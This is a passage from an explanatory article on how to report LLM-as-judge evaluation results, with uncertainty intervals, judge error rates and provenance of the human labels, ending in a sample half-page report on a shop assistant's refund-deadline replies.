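According to Arawjo, the US standards agency NIST and the Canadian AI Safety Institute have proposed guidelines that call for confidence intervals and steps to reduce judge error. Fiedler gives a more specific checklist, under which authors should report whether their figures are raw or corrected and by what method, where the human labels came from and how many there were, and which sources of uncertainty the intervals include. They should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals, separately for each model in a comparison. If these look bad, authors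 should make a weaker claim rather than look for the correction that gives the most favourable number.

Readers also need the judge's exact version, the full prompt with its criteria and examples, and the qualifications of the human raters and how often they agreed. For comparisons, they need to know how the study handled ties and answer order. The shop's report could fit on half a page:

```
RESULT
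About 81% of replies state the return deadline correctly
(95% interval: 74% to 88%). The judge passed 90%.

REPLIES
5,000 replies from assistant version A, 1-7 December 2026.

JUDGE
Model and version: {model}. One run, temperature 0.
Full prompt attached.

HUMAN LABELS
100 further replies, a random sample from the same week.
Three refund staff labelled each one; the majority decided.

Measured against staff labels, the judge passed 76 of 80 good replies (95%; interval 88% to 98%) and failed 8 of 20 bad replies (40%; interval 22% to 61%).

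METHOD
Prediction-powered inference, judge weight 0.52.
The interval reflects the sampling of replies and labels.

LIMITS
The judge misses most bad replies, so staff should not use
it to approve individual replies. We have no labels for
version B and make no comparison with it.
```
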